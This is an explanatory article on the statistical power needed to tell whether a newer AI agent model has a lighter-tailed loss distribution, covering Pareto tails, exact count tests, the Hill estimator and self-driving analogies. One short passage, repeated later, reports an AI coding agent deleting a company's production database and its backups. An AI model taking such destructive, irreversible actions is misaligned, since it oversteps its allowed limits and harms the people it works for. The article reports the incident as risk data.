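# Statistical power to tell whether a newer AI agent model has a lighter-tailed loss distribution

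## What it means for a newer agent to have a lighter tail

An AI agent is a language model that takes an instruction in ordinary words, plans how to carry it out, and acts, for example by editing files, placing orders or moving money. Most of this work does no damage, but occasionally an agent causes a loss, which can range from an hour of someone's time to a lost database or a lawsuit. A model's loss distribution describes how likely each size of loss is, and its tail covers the rare, very large losses. One model has a lighter tail than another when a smaller share of its losses are large.

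Whether a newer model is cheaper to run depends on the size of its failures as well as their number. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. The report also suggests that the largest single losses are growing. Its examples range from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up to a suit over Google's AI search, in which a solar company's lost contracts come to tens of millions of dollars. Both claims are tentative, because the usage and incident data are, by the report's own account, too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and the case for growing losses relies heavily on a handful of lawsuits.

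Still, the combination is possible in principle. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, writes it down as a mixture. With probability 1 − ε an automated step behaves like older, well-understood automation, and with a small probability ε its outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. An upgrade can then lower the average error and make a catastrophe more likely at the same time. (Perrier leaves ε to expert judgment until data exist, so this is a way to model the problem and no evidence that agents behave like this.)

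### Tasks, incidents and losses

A task is one piece of work that someone gives an agent. The number of tasks measures exposure, as vehicle-miles do in road safety. A loss is the damage one task causes, in dollars, and an incident is a task whose loss exceeds a stated recording level.

An analysis has to state its recording level, because people use "incident" for very different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events that involve agents. In 336 of them a generative system took the action, and only 81 of those 336 involved realized harm. An analyst who counts all 336 as incidents could therefore report about four times as many as one who counts only those with realized harm.

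On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the founder at first counted three months of customers' reservations as lost, though the data was later recovered.

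Frequency is the number of incidents per task. Severity is the size of the loss once an incident has occurred. Multiplying the two gives the figure that matters most to whoever pays:

expected loss per task = frequency × mean severity

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits frequency further, into the probability that the system fails and the probability that a failure causes harm. The second probability depends on how much the system does before a human can step in. This split helps explain whether frequency fell because the model is better or because the controls around the same model are tighter. A count of incidents alone gives only the product of the two probabilities.

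Three more terms concern the tail itself. The threshold, u, is the loss above which an analyst models the tail. It can equal the recording level or sit well above it, since small losses often follow a different pattern from large ones. An exceedance is an incident whose loss is above the threshold, and k is the number of exceedances. The tail index, α, is the exponent in

P(loss above x) ≈ C·x^(−α) for large x.

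The constant C reflects how common large losses are overall. Each tenfold increase in x divides the probability of a loss above x by 10^α, so a larger α means a lighter tail. Some methods instead use ξ, the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the distribution of losses above a high threshold. For a power-law tail, ξ equals 1/α.

### Two hypothetical models

Take an older model, A, and a newer one, B. Each causes one incident above $1,000 per 10,000 tasks. From $1,000 upward their losses follow an exact Pareto distribution, which means that the power law holds over the whole range and not just far out:

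P(loss above x, given an incident) = (1,000/x)^α, with α = 1.2 for A and α = 1.5 for B.

These inputs are invented so that the sample sizes of different methods can be compared, and they are not estimates for any real agent. Real inputs are hard to find. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for agents, draws on outside records of cyber, software and AI incidents for its cost components and severity scale, but does not treat those records as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims.

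Mean severity follows from a short sum. Every incident costs at least $1,000. To that, add the chance that the loss passes each further dollar, over all dollars up to infinity. For a Pareto distribution those chances add up to u/(α − 1), so

mean severity = u + u/(α − 1) = αu/(α − 1).

This gives $1,000 + $1,000/0.2 = $6,000 for A and $1,000 + $1,000/0.5 = $3,000 for B. With one incident per 10,000 tasks, the expected loss per task is $0.60 for A and $0.30 for B.

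Under A, the chance that an incident causes a loss above $1 million is (1/1,000)^1.2, or about one in 4,000, which works out to one such loss per 40 million tasks. Under B, the chance is (1/1,000)^1.5, or about one in 31,600, which works out to one per 316 million tasks.

Typical incidents look nearly the same for the two models. The median loss is about $1,780 for A and $1,590 for B, and a reviewer who read twenty incident reports from each would probably not notice a difference. Incidents above $1,000 are equally frequent by construction, so counting them cannot distinguish the models, however long the count continues. The models differ only in how losses are distributed above $1,000.

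### Fewer incidents, smaller losses, or a larger α

A newer model could halve expected loss in several ways, only one of which is a lighter tail. The table shows model A, followed by versions of it with one change each.

| Change to model A | Expected loss per task | One loss above $10,000 per | One loss above $1 million per |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0.60 | 158,000 tasks | 40 million tasks |
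| Half as many incidents | $0.30 | 317,000 tasks | 80 million tasks |
| Every loss half as large | $0.30 | 364,000 tasks | 91 million tasks |
| α of 1.5 instead of 1.2 (model B) | $0.30 | 316,000 tasks | 316 million tasks |

Halving the number of incidents makes losses of every size half as common. Halving every loss makes losses of every size above $1,000 rarer by a factor of 2^1.2, about 2.3. Neither change affects the ratio of million-dollar losses to ten-thousand-dollar losses, but raising α does. Model B has half as many losses above $10,000 as model A, a quarter as many above $100,000 and an eighth as many above $1 million.

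Model B and a version of A with half the incidents produce losses above $10,000 at almost the same rate, one per 316,000 tasks for B and one per 317,000 for the modified A. Above $1 million, their rates differ by a factor of four. An analyst with data only up to the tens of thousands of dollars could easily mistake a lighter tail for fewer incidents, or the reverse, and that mistake would matter to anyone exposed to million-dollar losses.

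Uniformly smaller losses can also be mistaken for less frequent incidents. If every loss of model A halves, some incidents fall below the $1,000 recording level and vanish from the records, while the remaining losses follow the same Pareto distribution as before, with the same α. The records look exactly as they would if the losses had stayed the same size and incidents had become rarer, at one per 23,000 tasks. The α of an exact power law depends only on the size of losses relative to the threshold, which is why estimates of α use those ratios.

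A newer agent can also cause fewer incidents but have a heavier tail. Suppose a successor to model A caused 80% fewer incidents, the reduction that Trout and colleagues estimate for frontier AI in general. Its expected loss would still be $0.60 per task if its α fell from 1.2 to about 1.03. The drop in incidents would be easy to see, but most deployments would never experience the rare, larger losses that offset it.

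### What α means for the mean and the variance

Mean severity is finite only when α is above 1. At 1 or below, the chance of a loss exceeding a given size falls too slowly as that size increases, and the mean is infinite. The average recorded loss then keeps climbing as incidents accumulate, because occasionally a single new loss outweighs most of what came before. Trout and colleagues write that when one loss can far exceed the rest of an insurer's portfolio, further policies add exposure to catastrophe faster than they add premium, and diversification stops working.

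No firm can lose an infinite amount, only what it owns or what a contract or a court makes it pay. Capped expected loss reflects this by counting every loss above a stated limit as that limit, so it is finite whatever α is.

When α is just above 1, the mean is finite, but a small error in α produces a large error in expected loss. With a $1,000 threshold, mean severity is $6,000 at α = 1.2, $11,000 at 1.1 and $21,000 at 1.05.

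The variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around their mean, is finite only when α is above 2, and neither Model A nor Model B has an α that high. The usual standard error of an average, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, requires a finite variance, so it doesn't give a valid margin of error for either model's mean loss.

The value of α also determines how much of the expected loss comes from large losses. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, losses larger than x make up a fraction (u/x)^(α − 1) of expected loss. Under model A, the 0.4% of incidents that cost more than $100,000 account for 40% of the total, and losses above $1 million account for 25%. Under B, those shares are 10% and 3%. Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose algorithm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Model A would cause a loss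 that big about once per 59 billion tasks, but about 7% of its expected loss comes from even larger losses. Some of the $0.60 therefore comes from events that no feasible trial would include, and an analyst who believes the figure is assuming that the power law holds for losses that large.

This affects how to interpret the growing losses that Trout and colleagues report. If the number of incidents doubles each year, it quadruples in two years, and the largest loss on record typically grows by a factor of 4^(1/α), or about 3.2 when α = 1.2, even if the severity distribution stays the same. A series of record losses is therefore weak evidence of a thickening tail unless the analysis accounts for the increase in incidents.

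### Tails that are not power laws

Losses need not follow a power law. With an exponential tail, each fixed increase in the size of a loss, such as $10,000, cuts the probability of exceeding that size by the same factor, so very large losses are very rare. With a lognormal tail, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Lognormal losses can be very spread out, but the probability of large losses eventually falls faster than under any power law, and the mean and variance are always finite.

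The next table compares the three. In each column, every incident costs more than $1,000 and 6.3% cost more than $10,000, as under model A. The exponential and lognormal curves describe the part of a loss above $1,000, and the lognormal also has the same median as model A.

| Loss above | Power law, α = 1.2 | Lognormal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 820 | 1 in 16 trillion |
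| $1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 260,000 | less than 1 in 10^133 |

A few six-figure losses are enough to rule out this exponential. The lognormal is much harder to distinguish from the power law. Among 1,000 incidents, the power law predicts about four losses above $100,000 and the lognormal about one, and at the frequency of models A and B, it takes 10 million tasks to produce 1,000 incidents. The two distributions differ by a factor of more than 60 in the million-dollar row, but almost no record would have enough incidents to test that difference.

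A lognormal tail has no fixed α. A power law fitted to the lognormal column would have an exponent of about 1.7 between $10,000 and $100,000, and about 2.5 between $100,000 and $1 million. So the rule that uniformly smaller losses do not change α holds only for a true power law. If losses are lognormal and a newer model halves them all, a fixed threshold is further out in its distribution, where the curve is steeper, and the fitted α goes up. The tail could then look lighter partly because every loss shrank by the same proportion.

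### Significance level and power

A and B can be compared on only a limited number of incidents, so one set of losses will look lighter-tailed than the other by chance alone. A statistical test assumes that the newer model is no better, and finds an improvement only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. The significance level is the probability of finding an improvement when the two models are the same. At a 5% level, twenty comparisons of identical models would produce one false improvement on average. The test here is one-sided, meaning it checks only whether B's tail is lighter, so it does not distinguish a heavier tail from no change.

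Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. A test with 80% power misses one in five real improvements of that size. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a sample that gives 80% power to tell an α of 1.2 from an α of 1.5 gives much less power to tell 1.2 from 1.3. A result of "no significant difference" means little when it comes from a small sample, since the test may have had little chance of detecting one.

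Unless otherwise stated, every sample size from here on assumes a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. When an estimate's errors follow a bell curve, this requires a true difference of about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 for the significance level plus 0.842 for the power). Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of incidents, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many incidents.

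Either model has to run about a million tasks to produce 100 incidents above $1,000. Producing 100 incidents above $10,000 takes about 16 million tasks for model A and 32 million for model B.

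## Counting severe incidents: how many tasks a comparison of rates needs

The most direct way to compare two models' large losses is to pick a high level, count each model's losses above it, and divide each count by the number of tasks. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, because the size of a loss matters only for whether it passes the level. A $1.1 million loss and a $400 million loss each count as one. (Tests that also use the size of each loss come in a later section.)

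Dividing incident counts by the number of tasks can change the conclusion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that raw counts of self-driving incidents rose slightly over the years while incidents per million miles fell, and concluded that the counts reflect growing deployment more than growing risk. That may be right, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles over 23.4 million miles implies only about 39 incidents. Also, the miles cover California alone, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions.

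### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose every task has the same small probability λ of causing a loss above the chosen level, and tasks do not affect one another. The number of such losses in n tasks then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(exactly j losses) = e^(−nλ) · (nλ)^j / j!

The count's mean and variance are both nλ, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A count with a mean of 100 is typically off by about 10%, and one with a mean of four by about 50%.

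In *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) use this model for machine failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They show that the count divided by the exposure is the value of λ that makes the data most likely. Raw counts had the same problem at Azure as in the self-driving record, because interruptions grow with the number of machines, so Microsoft tracks interruptions per 100 machines running for a year.

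A count of zero gives an estimated rate of zero, which is plainly too optimistic for any real agent. The useful question is how high the true rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing nothing. The probability of no losses in n tasks is e^(−nλ). Setting this to 5% gives nλ = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so

95% upper bound on λ ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if model B runs 10 million tasks without a million-dollar loss, its rate of such losses could still be as high as one per 3.3 million tasks. Model A's true rate is one per 40 million, a twelfth of that bound, and A has a 78% chance of doing the same. Such a run is therefore almost no evidence that B is better than A.

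### The exact test for two counts

In practice, the counts for both models are uncertain. The standard test does not require knowing either model's underlying rate, because it uses only how the losses are divided between the models.

Let A run n_A tasks and B run n_B, and add up the losses above the level from both. Given that total, each loss independently came from B with probability

n_B·λ_B / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B).

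If the two rates are equal, λ cancels, and the probability is B's share of the tasks. With equal numbers of tasks it is one half, so B's count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The analyst calculates the probability of B having at most the observed number of losses and reports an improvement if that probability is 5% or less.

Suppose A has a million-dollar loss ten times and B has only one such loss, over the same number of tasks. If their true rates were equal, each loss would be equally likely to come from A or B, and the probability that B had at most one of the eleven would be 12/2,048, or 0.6%. B's rate is therefore significantly lower. With only four losses in all, no split can be significant at the 5% level, because even the most favorable one, with all four from A, has a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%.

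| Losses from both models together | Most that B can have for a significant result |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | none possible |
| 5 to 7 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 or 12 | 2 |
| 13 to 15 | 3 |
| 16 or 17 | 4 |

If A and B each run 100 million tasks, the expected total is 2.8 losses above $1 million, and there is an 84% chance of four or fewer. An analyst could therefore know before starting that the trial would probably be unable to detect a difference between the two rates.

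The test is somewhat cautious because losses come in whole numbers, which keeps its false-positive rate below 5%. With seven losses in all, B must have none for the test to conclude that its rate is lower, and the chance of that under equal rates is only 0.8%. With ten, B can have at most one, and the chance is 1.1%. Tests that do not treat the total as fixed get closer to 5%. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compares the two kinds of exact test on proportions and finds that tests without a fixed total have more power. Some of that gain should carry over to counts of rare losses, although it will not change the order of magnitude of the number of tasks needed.

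Clustering is a more serious problem. One faulty tool or badly written instruction can cause the same loss in many tasks, which breaks the assumption that tasks are independent. If losses arrive in groups of four, 40 losses carry about as much information as ten separate ones, and a test that treats them as 40 separate losses will find false improvements more than 5% of the time. Pandey and colleagues are not very worried about violations of the Poisson model. In one of their experiments the test did better on data that violated it, and on counts with a varying rate it did about as well as a test designed for such counts. But they were comparing the trade-off between false alarms and missed differences, and a test can do well on that trade-off while still giving more false alarms than its stated level. One remedy is to count root causes, so that a fault that affects 50 tasks counts as one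 event.

### How many losses it takes to detect a given ratio

A short formula gives the approximate sample size. Let r be the new rate divided by the old one, and let m be the number of losses expected from the older model. With equal numbers of tasks, the newer model's expected count is rm. The logarithm of the ratio of the two counts has a variance of about 1/m + 1/(rm). On that scale the true difference, |ln r|, again has to be about 2.49 standard errors. Squaring and solving for m gives

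m = 6.18(1 + 1/r)/(ln r)².

If the new rate is half the old one, the comparison needs 6.18 × 3/0.480, or about 39, expected losses from the older model and about 19 from the newer one. For a 20% reduction, the figures rise to 279 and 223.

The next table applies the formula to models A and B at three levels.

| Losses above | r | Expected losses, A and B | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.50 | 39 and 19 | 6.2 million |
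| $100,000 | 0.25 | 16 and 4 | 41 million |
| $1 million | 0.13 | 13 and 1.6 | 510 million |

At higher levels the two models differ more, so the comparison needs fewer losses. But losses get rarer much faster than the required number falls, so the number of tasks needed rises more than eightyfold from the first row to the last.

Counting only the incidents above $10,000 cannot show that model B has a lighter tail than model A. A significant result would show only that B causes fewer losses of that size, because halving the number of model A's incidents would give almost the same count above $10,000 as model B.

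### Losses above $1 million

The formula is least accurate in the last row of the table. It gives 510 million tasks per model, but the exact test reaches 80% power at about 400 million, where A's expected count is 10 and B's is 1.3. At 510 million, the exact test's power is about 90%.

The formula assumes that the logarithm of each count follows a bell curve. With an expected count of 1.6, B has no losses in about one trial in five, and zero has no logarithm, even though zero losses would be the strongest evidence that B's rate is lower. The formula also sets the significance threshold too high because it uses the wrong standard error. It uses 0.83, the value when B's rate is an eighth of A's, and most of that comes from B's small count. The threshold should use the standard error for equal rates, which is about 0.53 for the same total count. At 39 and 19 expected losses, these errors nearly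 vanish, and the exact test requires about 40 and 20.

Even if the comparison needed only 400 million tasks per model, a firm that gave each model 100,000 tasks a day would take 11 years to finish it, and both models would be retired long before then.

If A's rate were known exactly, the comparison would need considerably fewer tasks. By the rule of three, B would then need about 119 million tasks without a million-dollar loss for the upper bound on its rate to fall below A's rate. B has only a 69% chance of completing that many tasks without such a loss, so 119 million is not an adequate sample size, though it is often read as one. To have at least 80% power, the test must allow one loss, which requires 189 million tasks and gives an 88% chance of success.

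However, measuring an older model's rate precisely takes a very long deployment. Model A would have to run about 4 billion tasks to produce 100 losses of $1 million or more, which would give a standard error of about 10% of the estimated rate.

### Kalra and Paddock on self-driving cars

The same problem arose for self-driving cars a decade earlier. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the report used that rate as the benchmark for three questions.

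The vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three.

Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At that rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles.

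If the vehicles' true fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are safer would take about 5 billion miles for a test with 50% power and more than 11 billion for one with 80% power, according to the report. Quoting the first figure without its power makes the task look half as hard as it is. For a true improvement of 5%, the mileage at 80% power rises to 215 billion.

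Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would take 12.5 years to answer the first question, 400 years for the second and about 500 years for the third. Less severe outcomes would require much less driving. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

These are best-case figures. The third calculation treats the human rate as exact, but Kalra and Paddock point out that it is uncertain, because one year's deaths give only an estimate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and human driving changes over time. They recommend a two-sample test, which would require more miles. The problem is worse when comparing two agent models, because the older model's record is usually no longer than the newer one's. If human drivers had driven only as far as the autonomous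 fleet, the formula above would require about 26 billion miles from each, instead of 11 billion from the fleet alone.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash counts alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The first three columns of figures below follow from its published rates and reductions. The last column applies the 39-event requirement to Waymo's own crash rates. It shows how far an older software release would have to drive before a comparison could detect that a newer release had halved the rate.

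| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Miles per release to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 58 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 132 million |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 3.5 billion |

For all three outcomes, the difference from human drivers is far too large to be due to chance. Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock in 2016 as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths, but the evidence on injuries came sooner than her report suggested, mainly because the improvement was around 80% and the report's main example assumed 20%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison that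 had already found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury after 7.1 million Waymo miles.

Waymo's figures depend on how it adjusts the human benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% below the human rate, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

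Having no severe crashes is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers if few were expected. According to an earlier Waymo post, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, where Waymo had none. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo also had no such crashes in Los Angeles by June 2026, but the benchmark there implies about ten, so a fleet at the human rate would have less than one chance in 10,000 of having none.

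Deaths are still too rare. Waymo does not report them separately, and says that it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths, so a fleet with none at all would have only just reached the edge of what the rule of three can show. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below that national figure, an exact test with 80% power would need about 580 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could get there around the end of 2027. (The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.)

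Waymo pools all its software releases, so none of this compares one version with another, which would be the closer parallel to comparing two agent models. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller portions would reduce statistical power, and the last column of the table shows how much. At 4 million miles a week, a release would need about 14 weeks of driving to compare injury crashes and 17 years to compare serious ones. The driverless record is good evidence that a very large improvement over human drivers shows up in counts, but it also suggests that counts of severe events will rarely distinguish one release from the next.

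### Prior evidence and milder events

One could object that these sample sizes ignore what an analyst knows before the count begins. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for B's rate based on earlier evidence, and updates it as tasks accumulate. Suppose A's rate is known and the prior is exponential with a mean equal to that rate. This prior has the same effect as 40 million loss-free tasks, so B needs only about 80 million loss-free tasks, instead of 119 million, for a 95% probability that its rate is below A's.

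The prior can also decide the comparison before B has run any tasks. If its mean is a tenth of A's rate, the probability that B is better already exceeds 99.99%. So a prior has to be defensible to someone who doubts the conclusion, and it is hard to say what would justify one for million-dollar losses. Simulation is one possible source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such evidence is about the severe events themselves, but it can be no more reliable than the simulation.

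Another objection is that milder events are much more common and are also informative. Bishop (2016) raised it in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND report posted to a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued for counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. From the report's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

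The argument works if the ratio of mild to severe events stays the same, which can be checked against Waymo's record. If the human ratio had held, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have involved serious injuries or deaths. About three did, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. Injury crashes correctly indicated the direction of the change in severe crashes but understated its size.

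A plausible reason for the shift is that some types of crash fell more than others. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. A type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). If the types differ in severity, the ratio of severe to mild crashes changes too.

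Backups, spending limits and human approval are the nearest equivalents of seat belts for agents, and they can stay in place when one model replaces another. A stable ratio is therefore more plausible where the agent can't reach these controls. At PocketOS the agent could reach them, and it deleted the backups too.

With a power-law tail, α fixes the ratio of mild to severe losses, so an analyst who assumes the same ratio for both models has already assumed that neither tail is lighter, which is the question being tested. B has half as many losses above $10,000 as A, so the analyst would predict that B also has half as many million-dollar losses, instead of an eighth as many.

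A count can also overstate the improvement in large losses. An example is the successor to model A that causes 80% fewer incidents but has an α of about 1.03. From a count of incidents above $1,000, we would infer that million-dollar losses had also fallen by 80%. But they would have fallen by only 37%, and losses above about $17 million would have become more common.

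## Estimating the tail index from a few large losses

Comparing only million-dollar losses takes hundreds of millions of tasks because it leaves out every smaller loss in the record. If losses above some threshold follow a power law, the same α describes all of them, so the more common losses above the threshold also provide information about the rare ones. This requires an assumption about the shape of the tail that a few dozen losses can rarely confirm.

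### The estimator for a Pareto tail

Take k losses, X₁ to X_k, from a Pareto distribution above a fixed threshold u. The probability density of a loss of size x is αu^α/x^(α+1). Multiplying the densities of all k losses gives the likelihood, and its logarithm is

ln L = k ln α − α Σ ln(Xᵢ/u) − Σ ln Xᵢ.

The last term does not contain α. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives k/α = Σ ln(Xᵢ/u), so the value of α that makes the losses most likely is

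α̂ = k / Σ ln(Xᵢ/u).

In words, divide each loss by the threshold, take logarithms, average them, and invert the average. The average itself estimates ξ, which is 1/α.

Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, derived the same calculation without assuming anything about losses below the tail. Hill's estimator uses the k largest losses and replaces the fixed threshold u with the (k+1)th largest loss. For an exact power law, the precision is the same, because the k largest losses, each divided by the (k+1)th, behave like k new draws above a fixed threshold.

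### How precise the estimate is

The chance that ln(X/u) exceeds t is the chance that X exceeds u·e^t, which is e^(−αt). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Multiplied by 2α, each one follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum of k independent ones has 2k degrees of freedom. Since Σ ln(Xᵢ/u) equals k/α̂,

2kα/α̂ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

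That distribution has mean 2k and standard deviation 2√k, so the relative error of α̂ is about 1/√k, or about 32% with 10 exceedances and 10% with 100. The distribution is exact for any k, so an analyst can use it to calculate a confidence interval even from very few losses.

Here are ten invented losses above a threshold of $1,000: $1,050, $1,150, $1,250, $1,400, $1,600, $1,900, $2,300, $3,100, $5,200 and $18,000. Dividing each loss by $1,000 and adding up the natural logarithms gives 8.36, so α̂ = 10/8.36 = 1.20. The middle 95% of a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom runs from 9.59 to 34.17. Multiplying α̂ by 9.59/20 and by 34.17/20 gives a 95% interval from 0.57 to 2.04. That range includes both tails with an infinite mean and tails with a finite variance, so ten incidents, which model A takes about 100,000 tasks to produce, give almost no information about which kind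 of tail it has.

The largest loss accounts for about a third of the sum of logarithms. If it had been $180,000 instead of $18,000, α̂ would have fallen to 0.94, while the average loss would have risen from about $3,700 to $19,900. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of an extreme loss, which is the main reason α is easier to estimate than the mean.

The next table shows the interval around an estimate of 1.2 for larger samples and the number of tasks model A would need at two thresholds.

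| Exceedances | 95% interval for α | Tasks, threshold $1,000 | Tasks, threshold $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.71 | 250,000 | 4 million |
| 50 | 0.89 to 1.55 | 500,000 | 7.9 million |
| 100 | 0.98 to 1.45 | 1 million | 16 million |
| 400 | 1.09 to 1.32 | 4 million | 63 million |

An estimated tail index of 1.2 needs about 130 exceedances before its interval excludes 1. With fewer, the loss record alone is not enough to conclude that mean severity is finite.

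The estimate is also too high on average, by a factor of k/(k − 1). Replacing k with k − 1 in the numerator removes this bias and lowers the estimate for the ten losses from 1.20 to 1.08. The correction is small compared with the width of the interval, but it raises the mean severity given by the formula from about $6,100 to $14,000. The bias also matters when samples differ in size. If two models both had an α of 1.2, the uncorrected estimate would average 1.21 for one with 100 exceedances and 1.33 for one with 10. A newer model with fewer incidents would therefore look lighter-tailed on average even if its tail were the same.

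### Two meanings of α

Published values of α are comparable only if they use the same definition. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard guide to fitting power laws, uses α for the exponent of the density, which is one more than the tail index, so its estimator is 1 + k/Σ ln(Xᵢ/u).

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law to the 51 wars from 1823 to 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths and reported α = 1.53 ± 0.07. Read as a tail index, that would resemble model B's, with a finite mean of about 2.9 times the threshold. The tail index is in fact 0.53, and the fitted law has no finite mean. (The reported error agrees with the rule above, since 0.53/√51 is 0.07.)

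Some statisticians use "tail index" for 1/α, the quantity called ξ here. In their usage, a larger tail index means a heavier tail.

### Choosing the threshold

Real losses seldom follow a power law over their whole range. A low threshold includes smaller losses that don't fit the power law, which biases the estimate of the tail index, but a high threshold leaves so few losses that the random error is large.

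A fixed cost per incident is enough to distort the estimate. Suppose each of model A's incidents takes $2,000 of staff time to investigate, in addition to its Pareto loss. This raises the smallest possible loss from $1,000 to $3,000 but barely changes a million-dollar loss, so the losses are closer together on a logarithmic scale than the Pareto losses alone.

| Threshold | Exceedances in 1,000 incidents | Estimate of α in a very large sample | Standard error with 1,000 incidents |
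|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 1,000 | 2.31 | 0.07 |
| $10,000 | 82 | 1.36 | 0.15 |
| $30,000 | 18 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| $100,000 | 4 | 1.21 | 0.6 |

The true α is 1.2 throughout. At the lowest threshold, the estimate is precise but nearly twice the true value, and the standard error does not reflect this bias. At the highest threshold, the bias is almost gone, but four losses are too few for a useful estimate.

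Analysts traditionally look for a compromise using the Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k. They find a flat stretch and read α from it. With few losses the plot is hard to interpret, because neighboring points share most of their data. For the ten invented losses, the estimate drifts from 1.14 at k = 9 to 0.88 at k = 2, but chance alone could easily produce this apparent trend.

Larger samples don't always help. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found that the Hill plot works best when the distribution is Pareto or very close to it. They wrote that "one would have to be paranormal to discern with confidence the true value" from the plot for 5,000 draws from a different heavy-tailed distribution. They recommend a second plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to the estimates that use only the largest losses.

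Insurance claims show how much the choice of threshold can matter. Drees and colleagues use large Danish fire losses as an example of a clear and informative Hill plot. van Zyl (2014), in *Estimating the Tail Index by using Model Averaging*, reports that a threshold of around 10 million kroner gives an α of about 2.01 for those losses. His own method, which averages over many thresholds, gives 1.44 with an average threshold of 4.7 million. Only the first estimate implies a finite variance. They disagree even though the record has more than 2,000 losses above a million kroner, far more than most agent deployments will produce.

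Clauset and colleagues replace the visual judgment with a rule. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits α to the losses above it and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The analyst then picks the threshold with the smallest gap. In their simulations, the method needed about 1,000 losses in the power-law part of the distribution to locate its start well, which would take 10 million tasks for model A. They had deliberately made the start hard to find, so an easier case might need fewer losses.

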